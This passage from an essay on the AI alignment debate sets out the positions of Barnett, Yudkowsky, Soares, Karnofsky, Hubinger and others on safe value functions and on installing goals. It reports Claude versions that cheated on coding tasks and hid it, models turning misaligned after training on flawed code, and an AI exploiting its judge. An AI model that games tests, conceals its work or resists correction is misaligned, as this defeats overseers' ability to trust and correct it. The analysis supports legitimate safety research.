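Yudkowsky's older writing supports Byrnes's reading. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky called setting a Friendly AI's values "an extremely meta operation". He meant something like CEV, not the programmers' own moral views.

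Barnett agreed that building an AI to carry out CEV would require much more than GPT-4 could supply, but he replied that MIRI itself had advised against starting with CEV. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets. The version on Arbital adds that the first AI "should probably be a Task AGI", which carries out limited tasks for its users. Its designers might have to describe how to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other harm, but they would not have to describe everything that people value. Barnett considered GPT-4 substantial progress towards this more limited goal.

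Barnett's reply is strong because it uses MIRI's own strategy to show that present-day human judgement may be enough for a first AI. But it changes the question, because he first argued that people were close to finding a human value function and here argues that they may not need a complete one.

Even limited tasks can involve unfamiliar plans. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that people could not have imagined and that human concepts fit badly. He can't give a direct example, because any option he described would be one a human had thought of. If he is right, people's present values may not clearly determine whether some plans are good, in which case even a perfect model of those values couldn't either.

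Another researcher, David Krueger, made a similar point about the number of options. An AI with slight errors in its values might be safe as a chatbot but unsafe as a robot, because a robot has many more ways to act on the errors.

### Whether anyone thought the scores were safe to maximize

Barnett came closest to saying that GPT-4's judgements would be safe to maximize exhaustively. He wrote that people could, hypothetically, connect an explicit value function to a "generic function maximizer" and get a benevolent AI. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether Barnett really meant that people could prompt a model with "How good is this outcome?", build an agent to maximize the answer, and be finished.

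Barnett did not think so. He said a model of this kind could provide a good reward signal for training, but people would still need better ways to supervise very capable systems, partly because a human-level account of human values might have "weird bugs" when an AI optimized it to the extreme. With many caveats, he gave the general strategy a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction if researchers also found a way to get an AI to adopt its intended goal.

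Nobody in the debate claimed that GPT-4's scores were safe to maximize exhaustively. Soares, on the pessimists' side, argued that answering moral questions was the wrong test. He thought the hard part was picking out something "robustly worth optimizing for", rather than knowing whom to call when a woman in labour has a flat tyre. He doubted that ordinary people could pick out such a thing directly either, so it didn't reassure him that GPT-4 answered moral questions nearly as well as they did.

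Barnett's strategy still needs a judge that is hard to fool, as Kokotajlo showed with another example. Suppose an AI wants to produce whatever its judge would rate highly when the judge is working normally. One day it reads a paper containing a harmful text that would get full marks. Nobody has tampered with the judge, so the AI writes out the text. This AI has the same flaw as the boy who wants his mother's approval, so its judge must avoid giving high marks to any bad plan the AI is likely to find. Learned judges have failed to do this in experiments.

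Soares was more hopeful about finding a safe function than his reputation as a pessimist suggests. He thought sufficiently careful people could specify something worth optimizing if they did it indirectly, by pointing to what humans would find worthwhile. He estimated that this was less than 20% of the alignment problem, and thought most of the rest was getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal at all. But the specification would have to refer to real people rather than a model's idea of a person, because small mistakes in the model about how people reflect could lead to very different conclusions.

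When Barnett asked what future models would be unable to do, Soares suggested training one only on data from 1990 or earlier. He did not expect such a model to come up with anything like CEV when asked what superintelligent machines should do. If it did, that would show it could think fairly deeply about the problem, but Soares would not take this as a reason to use the model's own values as the target.

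A year after his essay, Barnett still stood by its argument but regretted its careless wording. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had all replied as if he had said that MIRI expected AI not to understand human values, although he had explicitly denied saying this in the essay.

### What each side has said since

Yudkowsky and Soares predict in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods, or an understanding of AI, remotely like today's. This prediction doesn't rule out success with better methods. They write in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website, that they are "not saying that the target literally can't be hit".

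The pessimists think it is hopeless to list every human desire and give each a weight. But they think humanity could in principle learn to make an AI pursue what people are trying to do, or would try to do if they were wiser. They don't expect this to work with present training methods, especially while companies are racing each other. They think it matters much more in practice that an AI lets people correct it when they discover a mistake.

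They also distinguish finding a function from installing it. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models trained to write flawed code also began to call themselves Nazis and misbehave in other ways. This suggests that good behaviour may come as a package too, perhaps because a model has something like an internal direction for "goodness". In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this mildly good news, but they doubt that the results would be good if a superintelligence pushed as far as it could in that direction. For example, the direction might give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. They add that even if the concept were good enough, nobody knows how to make an AI pursue only that concept.

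Some versions of Anthropic's Claude cheated on programming tasks and tried to hide it, though Claude says when asked that such behaviour is wrong. In *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain this by distinguishing what a model knows from what it cares about. The cheating is good evidence that a model can state a rule without reliably following it, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't care about the rule at all, since people also break rules they sincerely accept. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves doubt that it quite makes sense to speak of the preferences of models from mid-2025.

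*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* says that humanity should build superintelligence someday, and that locking civilization into twenty-first-century values would be dystopian. That view would rule out an AI that perfectly preserved the values people express today, even if it were completely obedient. This fits Byrnes's account of what MIRI means by human values.

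Recent optimists have mostly argued that people don't need to get everything right the first time. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. The article also quotes Garriga-Alonso, who worked on the theorem about heavy-tailed errors and thinks alignment is much easier than expected because people can "fail at it many times and still be OK". He thinks building new models takes too much capital for any single one to give its owner a decisive advantage.

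Neither of them claims that anyone has found a function that is safe to maximize. Their case rests on the feedback that Karnofsky thought was missing in 2012. That argument is convincing for mistakes that people notice and can undo, but much less so for the kind that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, which becomes apparent only when an AI is already too powerful to correct.

Karnofsky's idea of a tool also reappears in The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* According to the review, the book under review assumes that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly but has no long-term goals of its own. The reviewer would like to call this assumption fatally flawed but can't confidently do so. If people could build such a system, they might not need a safe utility function for an agent.

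Evan Hubinger takes a position between the two camps in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He has lowered his estimate of the chance that training a model purely to predict text would produce an agent with its own aims from 5–10% to 1–5%, because models have remained predictors even as they have grown much larger. He says the main trouble of this kind so far has come from models taking on misaligned personas. Evidence from current models can therefore lower the estimated risk of one way of installing the wrong goal without showing that the whole problem is easy.

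Barnett remains a critic of MIRI. He wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists it among the critiques of the book. Whether a claim is falsifiable depends on which of the four questions it answers. Experiments can test whether a particular training method installs the intended goal, at least in models that people can still study safely, but no experiment on a language model could refute the claim that a safe function exists among all mathematical functions.

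### Positions on the four questions

| Who | Does a safe function exist? | Can people find it? | Can they install it? | Does a safe AI need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2012 | He allows for one | Probably not, even with the best team | He assumes so for the sake of argument | No, people should build tools |
| Yudkowsky, 2012 | He doesn't question it | It is very hard, but specialists should try | It takes the same specialist skills | Even a tool needs well-designed scores |
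| Turner, 2022 | Quite possibly | No | He thinks people shouldn't try | No, an AI can have values without maximizing a score over all plans |
| Barnett, 2023 | He doesn't question it | A version as good as human judgement is close | Not yet | Not a complete one, for limited tasks |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2023–2025 | Yes, in principle | Perhaps one day, by pointing to it indirectly | Not with present methods | Not for a first AI with limited tasks, but it must accept correction |
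| Leike and Garriga-Alonso, recently | They don't discuss it | They don't discuss it | People can improve their methods with each model | Not if people can learn from their failures |

Nobody in the table answers no in the first column. The sharpest disagreements are in the last two columns, about whether present training methods can give an AI the intended goal and how much error people can tolerate. Yet much of the argument in 2023 was about whether GPT-4 understood or could state human values, and Barnett and MIRI were fairly close on that question.

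### Recurring slips

The same few misunderstandings account for much of the confusion.

- People hear "we cannot find one" as "there is none". Karnofsky's 90% was an estimate of how a human project would turn out. A reader who took it as a claim about all possible functions would wrongly conclude that more time, better methods or help from a safe tool could make no difference.
- People hear "there is one" as "we could use it". Yudkowsky has said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He said this to explain why he expects disaster even though he thinks alignment is possible, since nobody has the textbook.
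- People hear "a model can state our values" as "its scores are safe to maximize". A model might agree with careful people about nearly every plan, but an exhaustive search will find the exceptions.
- People hear "its scores are not safe to maximize" as "it is no use for safety". Pessimists are more prone to this one. A drug company, for example, could still use such a judge to reject dangerous experiments before anyone runs them.
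- People treat "it knows what we want" as "it wants what we want". The opposite mistake is to treat "we can't tell whether it cares" as "it doesn't care".
- People hear "alignment is very hard" as "only perfect values will do". Yudkowsky has said that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one crucial task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He thinks present methods fall short even of that.
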